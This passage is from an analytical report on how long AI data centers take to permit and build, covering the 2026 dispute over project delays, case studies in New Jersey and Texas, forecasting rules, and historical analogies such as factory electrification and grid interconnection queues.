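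That law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), goes further by letting developers go to court to enforce the existing one- and two-year limits on environmental reviews. Opponents have 150 days to challenge an approval. If a court finds a fault in the environmental review, the agency normally has up to 180 days to correct it while construction continues, according to National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*. Builders can also fill in up to two acres of wetlands and streams without an individual permit, four times the previous limit.

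In return, data centers must pay for the new power generation and transmission they need, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Labor unions and both the clean energy and fossil fuel industries supported the law. Many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it, and NRDC argues that the law leaves judges unable to stop illegal projects before they cause damage.

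BAAJA is too new to have shortened any project. It would probably have helped Jupiter only a little, because New Mexico decides on the air permit and access to state trust land. The law narrows historic preservation reviews, which might have saved the pipeline's expedited application. But it leaves the separate court procedures for gas pipelines in place, according to *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

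Mondaq's *FERC Hits The Gas* reported that FERC has also proposed to stop routinely requiring models of how pollution from pipeline compressor stations would spread. That could speed up pipeline reviews, but state air permits would still require their own modeling, the step at which Jupiter had problems.

### Timelines in other countries

Carnegie's report estimates how long a large, capable developer needs to get from project approval to the first running chips:

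| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The estimates draw on completed and announced projects and average two ways of supplying power, a grid connection and temporary gas turbines. The US figure assumes a favorable state such as Texas. OpenAI's site in Abilene started its first phase in 13 months, while the American company Colt opened a smaller data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

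The war in Iran could reduce the Gulf's advantage. The figure for the United Arab Emirates leaves out the war's effects, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume would add six months in a short conflict and a year in a long one, bringing the total to 28 or 34 months. In their financial model, one more year of delay in the United States would drop it from second to fifth among ten countries. China isn't one of the ten, so it has no comparable figure.

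Europe has struggled to turn plans into construction. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building large AI computing sites in June 2025, but a year later work had not begun on any of the sites. France has tried to save time by identifying sites that are ready for development.

These comparisons leave out much of the delay that permits cause. Carnegie starts counting only when a project has all its major permits and a confirmed source of power, because earlier stages are often private and hard to compare. The 18-month gap between Germany and the United States therefore mostly reflects grid connections and construction. By this definition, the count for Project Jupiter had still not started in early December 2026, although its first buildings were almost complete.

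## How long data centers take to build and how often they are late

A typical US data center takes 18 to 24 months to build once the developer has its permits, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). Developers often promise to finish sooner. In 2026, several research firms disagreed about how many of that year's projects would open on time.

### From cleared land to running chips

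Crews clear and level the land, pour the foundations, and lay underground pipes and cables. They then put up the shell, a frame of steel or precast concrete with walls and a roof. Much of the slow work remains when the building looks almost finished from outside. Electricians install transformers, switchgear, batteries and backup generators. Pipe fitters connect the halls to the chillers, large machines that remove heat.

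Commissioning tests single machines first and the whole building last. Engineers commonly bring in electric heaters that draw as much power as the servers would, then cut the main supply to see whether the backup takes over. They do this before the chips arrive because the chips cost more than the rest of the site, and they want to find faults first. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that the computing hardware for a gigawatt of servers costs about $30 billion and everything else $14 billion. After these tests, technicians move in the racks, connect the network and run test jobs.

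Large sites open one building at a time, so an opening date can refer to the first building or the last. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to start its first phase in March 2026 and reach full capacity 18 months later.

### Measuring construction from satellite images

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate when construction began at each large site, when the first computers started running, and when total power reached one gigawatt. Low-resolution images arrive about every three days, weather permitting, but high-resolution images arrive less regularly. The images don't show technicians installing racks inside, so Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI doesn't count the building as running until there is evidence of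 both.

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the size and number of its chillers and cooling towers. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how fast the fans run. It was almost exact in the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity, and within a factor of 1.5 of other reference points. A 1.5-fold error can still shift the estimated dates by months. If a site growing by 100 megawatts a month appears to have reached a gigawatt but has only 670 megawatts, the estimated date is more than three months too early.

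In November 2025, Epoch AI reported that large US sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt of capacity after construction starts. This range relied partly on forecasts, because five of the sites were not due to reach a gigawatt until 2026. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expected to reach a gigawatt in February 2026.

Colossus 2 probably took longer than 12 months to reach a gigawatt. In a June 2026 list of record-setting sites, Epoch AI put Meta's Prometheus first, with 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May, and expected Colossus 2 to pass it in July with 1.1 million. Colossus 2 must therefore have had less than 760,000 in May. With GB200 chips, that much capacity needs about 630 megawatts of IT power, or 820 megawatts including cooling and other overhead, so the site was probably still below a gigawatt. If it passed a gigawatt in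 July, it took about 17 months, which is still very fast.

### Why Colossus 1 is a poor guide

xAI built the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days largely by skipping steps. It moved into an existing warehouse, so it had no land to clear and no shell to put up, and its gas turbines spared it the wait for a larger grid connection. The first phase was also small by current standards. About 100,000 H100s need 145 megawatts of IT power, or less than 200 megawatts in total, a fifth of a gigawatt site.

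Few places have an empty building of the right size with enough gas nearby. Even xAI planned to take a year to build Colossus 2, three times as long as Colossus 1 took.

In 2025, Meta saved time by installing chips in large weatherproof tents before the concrete walls of the permanent buildings had cured. The satellite analysis firm SynMax reports in *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) that the first structures appeared eight weeks after land clearing, and that the project was the fastest of the 138 it examined. But Meta's 11 projects took longer on average than the industry's. SynMax excludes the tents from its typical build times because they carry more operational risk.

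### The 2026 dispute

In February 2026, the data firm Sightline Climate (2026) predicted that 30 to 50% of the data center capacity due to open worldwide that year would not open by year-end. It counted about 140 projects larger than 50 megawatts, totaling at least 16 gigawatts. Only about 5 gigawatts were under construction, and the other 11 showed no progress beyond an announcement. In 2025, 26% of the expected capacity was late.

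The claim became stronger as news outlets repeated it. Axios reported in *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) that up to half of all projects could face delays, although Sightline had estimated a share of capacity, not projects. By April, after Bloomberg published Sightline's figures for the United States, other outlets were reporting that half of the data centers had been canceled or delayed, although Sightline's announcement doesn't mention cancellations.

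Sightline's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. If 50 to 70% of the 16 gigawatts opened on time, that would be 8 to 11 gigawatts, so at least 3 would have to come from sites where nobody had started building. Sightline says construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so almost none of those sites could open on time. Either Sightline's forecast was too optimistic or the company had missed a lot of construction.

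In July, the energy data firm Currence published figures that almost certainly come from the same data as Sightline's, so they don't independently confirm the estimate. The figures Patrizio (2026) quotes from Currence's report in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* are identical to Sightline's, including the number of data centers tracked, 777. The figure of 5 gigawatts under construction was by then five months out of date.

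In April, the Financial Times reported SynMax's independent estimate that about 40% of US projects due in 2026 would open more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). One example was a 1.4-gigawatt site in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle is developing for OpenAI. The site was due in the second half of 2026, but images from early April showed construction on only one of its ten planned buildings. OpenAI and Oracle said the project was on schedule.

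SynMax looks for cleared land and the first structure, then uses past projects to estimate when a building will open. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* gives the dates for several buildings, from which one can work out how long it allows:

| Building | First structure | Company's date | SynMax's median estimate | Days from first structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC01 | March 3, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | April 20, 2027 | 413 |
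| CMH-02-1 | November 13, 2025 | June 30, 2026 | December 31, 2026 | 413 |
| CMH-02-2 | March 24, 2026 | December 31, 2027 | May 11, 2027 | 413 |

For all three buildings, SynMax adds 413 days, or about 14 months, to the date of the first structure. It therefore expects two of them to be six to ten months late and the third more than seven months early. These estimates are based on typical build times, so a developer with an unusually fast method could finish sooner.

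A late project can also appear on schedule if the company has changed the planned date. SynMax notes that companies often announce a date years in advance and later move it without saying so. SynMax has begun to track both the original date and the current one.

The third firm, SemiAnalysis, called the reports of widespread delay nonsense. Knuhtsen and colleagues said the firm's forecast for the end of 2026 had barely changed in six months. They also disputed Sightline's count of what was under construction. According to their satellite data, the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves.

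The firms were measuring different things:

| Firm | Projects counted | What "late" means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | Announced sites over 50 MW, worldwide | Not open by the end of 2026 | 30–50% of capacity |
| SynMax | US projects due in 2026 | Over three months behind the company's date | About 40% of projects |
| SemiAnalysis | North American projects it considers likely | A change in its own forecast | About 1% for cloud companies' own sites, under 5% for leased ones |

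All three results can be true at once. Suppose developers announce ten equal sites for 2026, and four have no permits or equipment. SemiAnalysis would leave those four out from the start. If the other six open on time, its forecast doesn't change, while a firm that counted all ten finds that 40% are late. The total can also stay the same despite delays at some sites if others open early.

SemiAnalysis gives examples of announcements that a careful forecaster would not have counted. Energy Abundance promised 300 megawatts in 2026 at a 5-gigawatt campus, but satellite images show no work there. APR Energy announced a Texas campus in June 2025 with a first phase due in early 2026, but it was still looking for a customer and a developer.

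### What the year's results support

In May, Goldman Sachs made a more cautious estimate, expecting about 60% of the capacity due in the coming year to open on time, and about 50% over two years. It found that about 72% of data centers due within four quarters had opened on time in the past. Duplicate applications account for some of the capacity that doesn't open on schedule.

After this discount, Goldman Sachs expected 11.5 gigawatts to open in the last three quarters of 2026. That implies developers had scheduled about 19 gigawatts for those quarters (11.5 / 0.6). Adding the 2.2 gigawatts that opened in the first quarter gives about 21 for the year. In January, SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* gave a similar total of 22.6 gigawatts and forecast a shortfall of at least 4. By April, SynMax thought only about 10 gigawatts were likely to open.

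No firm has yet published a full count of the capacity opened in 2026, but construction data allow a rough estimate. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) reported in November that 58 gigawatts were under construction in the United States, about twice as much as a year earlier. Developers had started 38 gigawatts over that year. If about 29 gigawatts were under construction at the start and developers abandoned no sites, then 29 + 38 − 58 = 9 gigawatts opened during those 12 months. Because "twice" is rounded, the true figure could be between 6 and 12 gigawatts.

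This fits SynMax's April estimate better than Goldman Sachs's total of almost 14 gigawatts, though a strong fourth quarter could narrow the gap. It would also mean that roughly half of the capacity scheduled for 2026 is late or was never a real project, so Sightline was about right that developers would miss their announced dates by a wide margin. The same data support SemiAnalysis's claim about how much construction was under way, because at least 20 of the 58 gigawatts must have been under construction before November 2025, although some of those sites were not due until 2027 or later.

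SemiAnalysis' own forecast is harder to judge because the company sells the detailed figures to clients, so outsiders can't compare them with the data centers that opened. The lack of revisions by June also doesn't show that the forecast was correct. The other firms sell construction data too, and each benefits from persuading customers that public schedules are unreliable.

Goldman Sachs expects the country to add 36 gigawatts in 2027, more than four times its total for 2025. That would require more than 60% of the capacity now under construction to open by the end of that year. In August, the CNN article *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built* (David Goldman, 2026) cited a JPMorgan estimate that construction had not yet begun on about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027. Most of that capacity will probably open in 2028 or later.

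### Faster construction and missed dates

SynMax also found that building has sped up. The 138 projects it studied were due in 2025 and made up 82% of the capacity the United States added that year. The typical project went from groundbreaking to opening five months faster than in older planning models. Very large sites took no longer than small ones, which SynMax attributes to standard designs, better control of supplies and temporary structures.

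The five months are the gap between what planners assumed and what happened in 2025. Some of that gap may exist because the assumptions were already too pessimistic. SynMax also leaves extreme delays out of its median. Still, the result is good evidence that construction itself is not getting slower as sites grow.

Developers can build projects faster and still miss their dates more often if they promise even shorter schedules. Delays before construction also matter, since the wait for a grid connection has lengthened. The time from first plan to first operation is what matters for forecasts of computing capacity, and a missed date alone is not evidence that this time is growing. Goldman Sachs's drop from 72% to 60% would be a sign of a growing lag, but the 60% is a forecast.

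### Nebius in New Jersey

In March 2025, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50-megawatt building of a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, after about four months of construction. It relied on precast concrete and factory-made parts to save time. DataOne had never built a data center in the United States. Its customer, the neocloud Nebius, will use the site to supply Microsoft.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed what happened from satellite images and public statements:

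| Date | Plan in March 2025 | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 25 MW | None delivered |
| September 2025 | 50 MW | Chillers for the first 25 MW going onto the roof |
| October 2025 | 50 MW | First 25 MW delivered |
| December 2025 | 100 MW | Chillers for the second 25 MW still going in |
| January or February 2026 | 100 MW | 50 MW complete |

The first building took 10 to 11 months, more than twice as long as planned, though SemiAnalysis still considers that very fast for the industry. The shell went up very quickly, but the electrical and cooling systems took much longer. Late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months.

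The chips may have started running even later. SynMax flew a drone with a heat-sensing camera over the site on March 9, 2026. Its report *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) said that the cooling equipment on the first building was uniformly cold, so the building was not yet operating. SemiAnalysis inferred delivery from the installed chillers, and a developer can hand over a building before the customer's servers are running. The two accounts are hard to reconcile if Nebius had been using the first 25 megawatts since October.

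Power then became a problem. In July, state inspectors found 62 gas generators on the site without air permits, and in September New Jersey fined DataOne $1.07 million, according to CBS News' *New Jersey hits Vineland data center with over $1 million fine*. At full output, the generators could supply about 123 megawatts, enough for roughly 47,000 modern chips. At $2.40 per chip-hour, revenue from those chips would cover the fine in less than ten hours. The order to stop could cost much more. DataOne had 45 days to get permits or shut the generators down, according to Infobae's *Un centro de datos recibe multa de 1,1 millones de dólares* (2026).

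DataOne disagreed with the state's decision but said it would apply for the permits. It called the generators temporary until its fuel cells are ready. But WHYY's *Vineland data center fined more than $1 million* reported that in August the company had received stop-work notices for starting construction for the fuel cells and a gas tank without the city's approval. By September, part of the campus was in use, and the whole site was due by the end of the year. That date looks doubtful, since the industry database that SynMax uses had listed dates between 2027 and 2029 for four of the six buildings.

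### Core Scientific in Denton

Core Scientific was preparing several sites for CoreWeave, including one in Denton, Texas. In late 2024, it expected to begin deliveries by mid-2025. A few months later, it planned to add 70 megawatts at Denton and reported permit problems. It also had to redesign some of the infrastructure because Nvidia's GB200 systems had changed. Its new target was to deliver 250 megawatts to CoreWeave by the end of 2025.

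By the second quarter of 2025, the company was also blaming weather and construction problems. SemiAnalysis suspects that an exploding transformer contributed. On October 29, two months before the deadline, satellite images showed several buildings at Denton without chillers. SemiAnalysis concluded that Core Scientific would miss the deadline and warned its clients before CoreWeave reported its earnings.

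None of these causes was unusual, and an experienced developer would have allowed time for some of them. The redesign was harder to avoid because the building had to fit a chip that was still changing. Both projects had most of their problems after work on the shells had begun, so photographs of the walls and roofs would have made them look closer to completion than they were.

### Shortages of electricians and pipe fitters

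The electrical and cooling work that delayed Vineland requires skilled workers who are in short supply. Construction executives told the Financial Times that sites lacked electricians and pipe fitters, a complaint that dates back to late 2025. Goldman Sachs lists labor and supply shortages as the most common causes of delay. In September, Martucci (2026) wrote in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that these shortages threatened even prominent projects backed by large technology companies.

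Higher pay attracts workers, but in the short run many of them come from other sites. Suppose two nearby projects each need 600 electricians for ten months, and the region has only 900. If they share the workers equally, both finish in just over 13 months. If one outbids the other for the 600 it needs, it finishes on time and the other takes 15 months. Over several years, higher wages should also bring more people into the trades.

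Companies in Abilene have paid inflated wages and housed workers on site, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. They are also ordering more equipment in factory-built modules, which reduces the skilled work needed at the site and moves some jobs to places where workers are easier to find. Electricians still have to connect and test the modules. None of these sources measures how many months of delay the worker shortages cause, so their share of the total delay is unclear.

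### How to discount an announced date

A forecaster can replace an announced date with an estimate based on what has happened at the site. SemiAnalysis looks for secured land, a definite source of power and approved permits, and takes a project seriously once it has at least two of these and preferably all three. A deposit on equipment with long lead times is another good sign. Combined with the build times above, this gives a simple rule:

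| Stage of the project | Estimated opening |
|---|---|
| Fewer than two of land, power and permits | At least two years away, if ever |
| Permits and power secured, equipment ordered | 18–24 months after the permits |
| First structure up | About 14 months after it appeared |
| Roof complete | About 5 months later, if cooling and power are in place |

The estimate should also reflect the developer's record, and the best guide is how late its earlier projects were. Adding six months is reasonable for a first-time developer, since the first building in Vineland took six or seven months longer than planned, but the exact number is uncertain because it rests on one project. The adjustment matters because newer developers account for 39% of planned US capacity, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth*. Large companies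 also differ in how realistic their dates are. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* describes Microsoft's dates as the most aggressive compared with visible progress and Google's as conservative.

Suppose three 500-megawatt buildings are all announced for the end of 2027. An experienced developer put up the first structure of one in August 2026, so it should open around October 2027. A first-time developer reached the same stage on the second building in the same month, so that one will probably open around April 2028. The third exists only as a press release. Of the 1,500 megawatts announced, a forecaster should count 500 by the end of 2027 and another 500 by mid-2028.

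Based on SynMax's figure of 413 days from first structure to opening, a building needed its first structure by November 13, 2026, to have an even chance of opening by the end of 2027. Projects that haven't broken ground also face more political risk. Cleanview counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause on data centers, and those states hold 41% of planned US capacity. Most of the pledges would affect only projects that haven't started.

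Goldman Sachs's 60% for the next year and 50% for the next two are reasonable starting points for a long list of announcements without details of each site. They apply to developers' schedules, so a forecast that already leaves out unlikely projects, such as SemiAnalysis's, needs a much smaller discount.

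## Earlier cases of infrastructure lag

Records of delayed data centers go back only a few years, but older technologies show how long efficiency gains can take to spread when they depend on buildings, wires and permits. In the five cases below, the delay ranges from months to about 35 years.

### Electric motors in American factories

In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) argues that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electric generators. Electric motors then supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, and took roughly two more decades to supply half.

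Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. The table uses figures from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive power | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Steam engines (million horsepower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 0.02 | 4.6 |
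| 1899 | 5% | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 1909 | 25% | 4.6 | 12.0 |
| 1919 | 53% | 15.6 | 11.5 |
| 1929 | 78% | 33.8 | 6.9 |

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that owners had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit of electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned even if only one machine was in use. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

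The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of total costs.

Much larger gains came from putting a motor on every machine. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and run overhead cranes where the shafts had been. An engineer who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. However, this system needed five to seven times as much motor capacity and worked best in a new building.

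Most factory owners waited to electrify. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to older plants that were still worth keeping. Electricity was also expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional utilities began to replace small local suppliers and factories' own generators. In the 1920s, companies invested heavily in new plants. Manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital, which had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, grew by more than 5% a year. David and Wright attribute part of this growth to a sharp rise in wages when mass immigration ended, which forced employers to use workers more efficiently.

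Devine's figures show two causes of the slow spread. In 1899, factories had 9.4 million horsepower of non-electric drive. Total capacity reached 18.6 million in 1909. If factories had added only electric drive after 1899 and scrapped no old engines, electricity would have reached half of total capacity by 1909, but it did so around 1918. Slow growth in total capacity explains about ten of the 19 years from 1899 to 1918. The other nine or so came from factories that kept buying steam engines and other older equipment.

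### Later criticism of the electricity story

More recent research suggests that factories could benefit from electricity quickly if they had a cheap supply. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) studied American industries between 1890 and 1940. Factories near hydroelectric plants had a large advantage because early power lines couldn't carry electricity far at a reasonable cost. The researchers compared industries that used a lot of power with those that used little, both within 70 kilometers of these plants and farther away.

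Near power plants, productivity in industries that used a lot of power was already growing faster by 1900, and the extra gain was about 10% by 1920. Factories there also changed their equipment and workforce within about ten years of electricity's arrival. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without regard to location, they found the familiar long delay. Their results suggest that much of the national delay came from waiting for cheap power.

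Individual factories show a similar benefit. In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) found that North Carolina manufacturers that adopted electricity increased their productivity and output relative to those that didn't. Owners who expected to gain the most may have electrified first, which would make the benefit look larger than it was.

The American experience may not apply elsewhere. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost to productivity from the spread of electric power. If they are right, widespread use of a technology does not guarantee a surge like that of the 1920s.

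Differences in price trends also weaken the comparison with computers. Computing power became more than 2,000 times cheaper in the 45 years after the first commercial computers, so mechanical calculators were worthless long before they wore out. The price of electricity never fell nearly as fast, so an old steam engine could remain worth running for decades.

The Fiszbein account fits AI computing better than David's does. A company with a new chip and no power is in much the same position as a factory owner in 1900 with no hydroelectric plant nearby. The need to redesign buildings also has a parallel, since dense racks don't fit older data centers. But AI companies mostly put new chips in new buildings, while factory owners had to decide whether to abandon plants that still made money.

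### Wind and solar power

Between 2010 and 2023, the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% worldwide, and the cost from new onshore wind farms fell by about 70%, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Wind and solar together grew from less than 3% of US electricity in 2010 to about 17% in 2024. Over the same period, new plants waited longer and longer to connect to the grid.

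Power plants go through much the same grid connection process as data centers, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks their waits in an annual report, *Queued Up*. The 2025 edition (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues) found that the median plant completed in 2008 had taken 22 months from its connection request to commercial operation. The median rose to 36 months for plants completed in 2015 and 55 months for those completed in 2024. The July 2026 edition puts it at more than five years, according to the American Public Power Association.

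Among plants completed between 2010 and 2024, those under 5 megawatts took a median of 18 months, while those of 200 megawatts or more took 56 months. The average solar request has more than tripled in size since 2015, so a shift toward bigger projects could explain part of the national increase.

Much of the added time came after the grid studies, so faster studies alone would not have removed it. The median time from a signed connection agreement to operation rose from 19 months for plants completed in 2015 to 35 months for those completed in 2024. That 16-month increase is most of the 19-month increase in total time, though the two figures cover different sets of plants. Rand and colleagues found an especially long wait in California, which they attribute largely to permits, transmission work, and the time developers need to buy equipment and find customers.

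Most proposed plants never open. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2019, only 13% was operating by the end of 2024. The share was 9% for solar without batteries, 15% for wind and 17% for gas. The new edition adds another year of requests and again finds that 13% of the capacity is operating, while 75% has been withdrawn. Even a signed agreement is weak evidence that a plant will be built, because developers later withdrew 43% of the capacity covered by agreements from 2000 to 2021.

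Some of the 87% of projects that weren't completed failed for reasons other than the grid. Developers submit speculative requests for power plants, as they do for data centers, and some fail to find a customer or financing. The median wait excludes withdrawn projects. If the projects with the worst delays are the most likely to be withdrawn, the true wait is longer than the published figure.

Texas connects power plants faster than most of the country. Its grid operator, ERCOT, lets them connect without first upgrading the wider network, and orders them to cut their output when the lines are full. Since 2010, plants there have waited an average of about 23 months from request to agreement, compared with 35 months for a similar type of connection elsewhere. In Texas, 22% of the capacity requested from 2000 to 2019 reached operation, the highest share of any region. The wait therefore depends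 on the connection rules as well as on how quickly companies can build power lines.

The process may now be getting faster. Capacity in the queues fell from almost 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 2,061 at the end of 2025, and several grid operators signed record volumes of agreements. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that projects withdrawn in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 40 months in 2024. Quicker withdrawals leave engineers with fewer doubtful projects to study. The median wait for completed plants will take years to reflect these changes, because a plant that opened in 2024 after the median wait had applied around the end of 2019, well before the recent reforms.

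The power delays in AI computing closely resemble this case, but the chip delays do not. Data centers use the same transmission network as power plants and often wait for the same kinds of upgrades. But a data center can generate its own electricity, and its owner loses far more money per megawatt by waiting than a power plant's owner does. Between 2015 and 2024, the wait for new power plants grew by about two months a year. Lovely's figures for data centers imply growth of more than six months a year since 2022, although from a much lower starting point.

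### The SunZia power line

The SunZia transmission line carries wind power about 550 miles from central New Mexico to Arizona, and most of it continues to California. Groom (2026) reported in *Biggest Ever US Clean Energy Project is Complete After Nearly Two Decades* that the line and its 3,650-megawatt wind farm cost $11 billion and became fully operational in June 2026. The developers applied for federal permission in June 2008 and hoped to open the first phase by 2013.

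The dates below come mainly from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich’s Work to Deliver on the Promise* and SunZia Transmission's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Annual Progress Report* (2026). Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, supported the SunZia project throughout.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2008 | The developers apply to the Bureau of Land Management |
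| May 2011 | The Defense Department accepts the route with a change |
| May 2012 | It withdraws its support, citing missile tests |
| May 2014 | The agencies agree to bury five miles of the line |
| January 2015 | The Bureau of Land Management approves the project |
| September 2016 | The developers receive the right-of-way across federal land |
| September 2018 | New Mexico regulators dismiss the state application |
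| December 2020 | The developers submit a new route for federal review |
| May 2023 | The Bureau of Land Management approves the new route |
| September 2023 | Construction begins |
| June 2026 | The project is fully operational |

The project spent more than 15 years in planning and permitting and less than three in construction. The military caused much of the early delay. White Sands Missile Range kept asking for other routes even after the Defense Department had accepted one, and the department later sided with the range. The dispute ended only after a research laboratory identified, in a classified study, ways for missile tests and the power line to coexist.

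After federal approval in 2015, New Mexico regulators found the developers' description of the route too vague. The developers also moved the line to avoid military airspace and reduce damage to wildlife habitat, which required another federal review. That review took two and a half years, from December 2020 to June 2023, according to the Federal Permitting Dashboard. A change made to satisfy one objector can therefore reopen approvals that others have already given.

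Some of the delay improved the project. The new route follows existing power lines through a wildlife refuge, so it disturbs less undeveloped land. After studying sandhill cranes, the developers changed the line's position, agreed to light it so birds could see it, and donated farmland and water rights to restore habitat. Even so, Heinrich told Reuters that a decision should take "five, six years, not 17."

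SunZia is relevant to data centers that depend on a new long-distance power line or pipeline, but a typical data center occupies one site and needs neither. Project Jupiter's pipeline, though far shorter, ran into a similar dispute over land. An AI company can usually avoid this kind of delay by choosing a site that already has a line or pipeline, as long as such sites remain available.

### Fiber-optic cable around 2000

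Telecommunications companies had the opposite problem in the late 1990s, when they built far more capacity than customers needed. Fiber-optic cables carry data as pulses of laser light through thin strands of glass. In 1996, the equipment maker Ciena introduced a system that sent 16 colors of light through one strand at once. Each color carried 2.5 gigabits per second, so the capacity of a strand rose from 2.5 to 40 gigabits per second. By about 2001, the best commercial systems offered 160 colors at 10 gigabits per second each, or 640 times the original capacity.

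Phone companies installed the new equipment at the ends of their cables and at amplifier stations. They didn't need to dig another trench or ask landowners for permission, so an upgrade could be finished in months. Some older fiber couldn't handle the fastest systems, but the method spread across the main long-distance routes within a few years.

Companies were laying a lot of new cable at the same time. Digging a trench costs much more than adding strands to a cable, so installing spare strands made sense. But many investors also believed a claim, popularized by the phone company WorldCom, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growth of about 12.5 times a year. In 1998, AT&T researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimated that traffic was only doubling about once a year, after a brief period of much faster growth in 1995 and 1996.

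In three years, traffic grows eightfold if it doubles every year and about 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days. A 640-fold improvement in equipment would have covered more than nine years of annual doubling without any new cable. Much of the new fiber sat unused, prices collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

Households waited much longer for fast connections. Only a few percent of American adults had broadband at home in 2000, and about half had it in 2007, according to the Pew Research Center. A company could upgrade a cable between two cities from a few locations, but it had to install or improve connections to millions of homes one neighborhood at a time. Customers who still used telephone modems gained little from the abundant capacity on the main routes.

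Upgrading existing fiber is like improving the software on chips that are already running, since neither requires a new site. Replacing old chips is less similar, since the building may need work first. Overbuilding would also have different effects in AI, because an unused chip loses much of its advantage within a few years, while unused fiber remains useful for decades. The closest equivalent to spare fiber would be finished buildings with spare power.

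### Data centers in the 2010s

*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that data centers' computing work grew 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose only about 6%, to 205 terawatt-hours. The paper measured computing work in "compute instances", roughly the number of separate server programs running at a time. Energy per instance therefore fell by a factor of 6.5/1.06 = 6.1, or about 20% a year.

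Several changes made this possible. New servers used less energy for the same work. Operators adopted virtualization, software that lets one physical machine do the work of several servers. Companies moved much of their computing from small server rooms to large cloud data centers, which kept machines busier and used less electricity for cooling. Most of these changes required new software, or new servers in buildings that already existed or were planned.

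There was a lag even while efficiency improved rapidly. The formula for the age of the installed stock gives a rough estimate of it. Suppose servers lasted about four and a half years on average, power use was almost flat, and all the savings came from new machines. If operators retired servers at random ages, the average efficiency in use would match that of the newest servers from about three years earlier. If every server lasted exactly four and a half years, the lag would be about two years. The true lag was probably shorter, because virtualization and better cooling also improved machines already in service. Efficiency could still improve by 20% every year because the lag stayed roughly constant, so a forecaster who extended the trend would not have needed to allow for another two or three years of delay.

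Energy use did not stay flat. Berkeley Lab estimated in 2024 that US data centers' use rose from about 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 to 176 in 2023, partly because of AI servers. Cloud companies in the 2010s could also save energy by moving work out of inefficient server rooms, but this saving is mostly unavailable to AI companies whose chips already run in large, well-managed sites. Still, this is the closest of the five cases to AI computing in how machines are replaced, because the equipment is similar and the same few cloud companies do much of the buying.

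### What separates months from decades

The table compares the five cases. Its definition of wide use varies by case, because a single power line either works or doesn't, while motors and servers spread gradually.

| Case | Gain available | In wide use | What took the time | Similarity to AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory motors | 1883 | Half of factory power by about 1918 | Durable factories, costly electricity, redesign | Access to power and unsuitable buildings |
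| Wind and solar | Steep cost declines from about 2010 | 17% of US electricity in 2024 | Grid studies, upgrades and permits, recently about five years per plant | Close for grid power |
| SunZia | Plans in 2006, application in 2008 | 2026 | Disputes over the route and repeated approvals | Sites that need long lines or pipelines |
| Fiber equipment | 1996 | Main routes by about 2000 | Installing equipment on existing cables | Software and, less closely, chip replacement |
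| Data center efficiency | New gains every year | About two to three years later, at most | Replacing servers | Close for chips |

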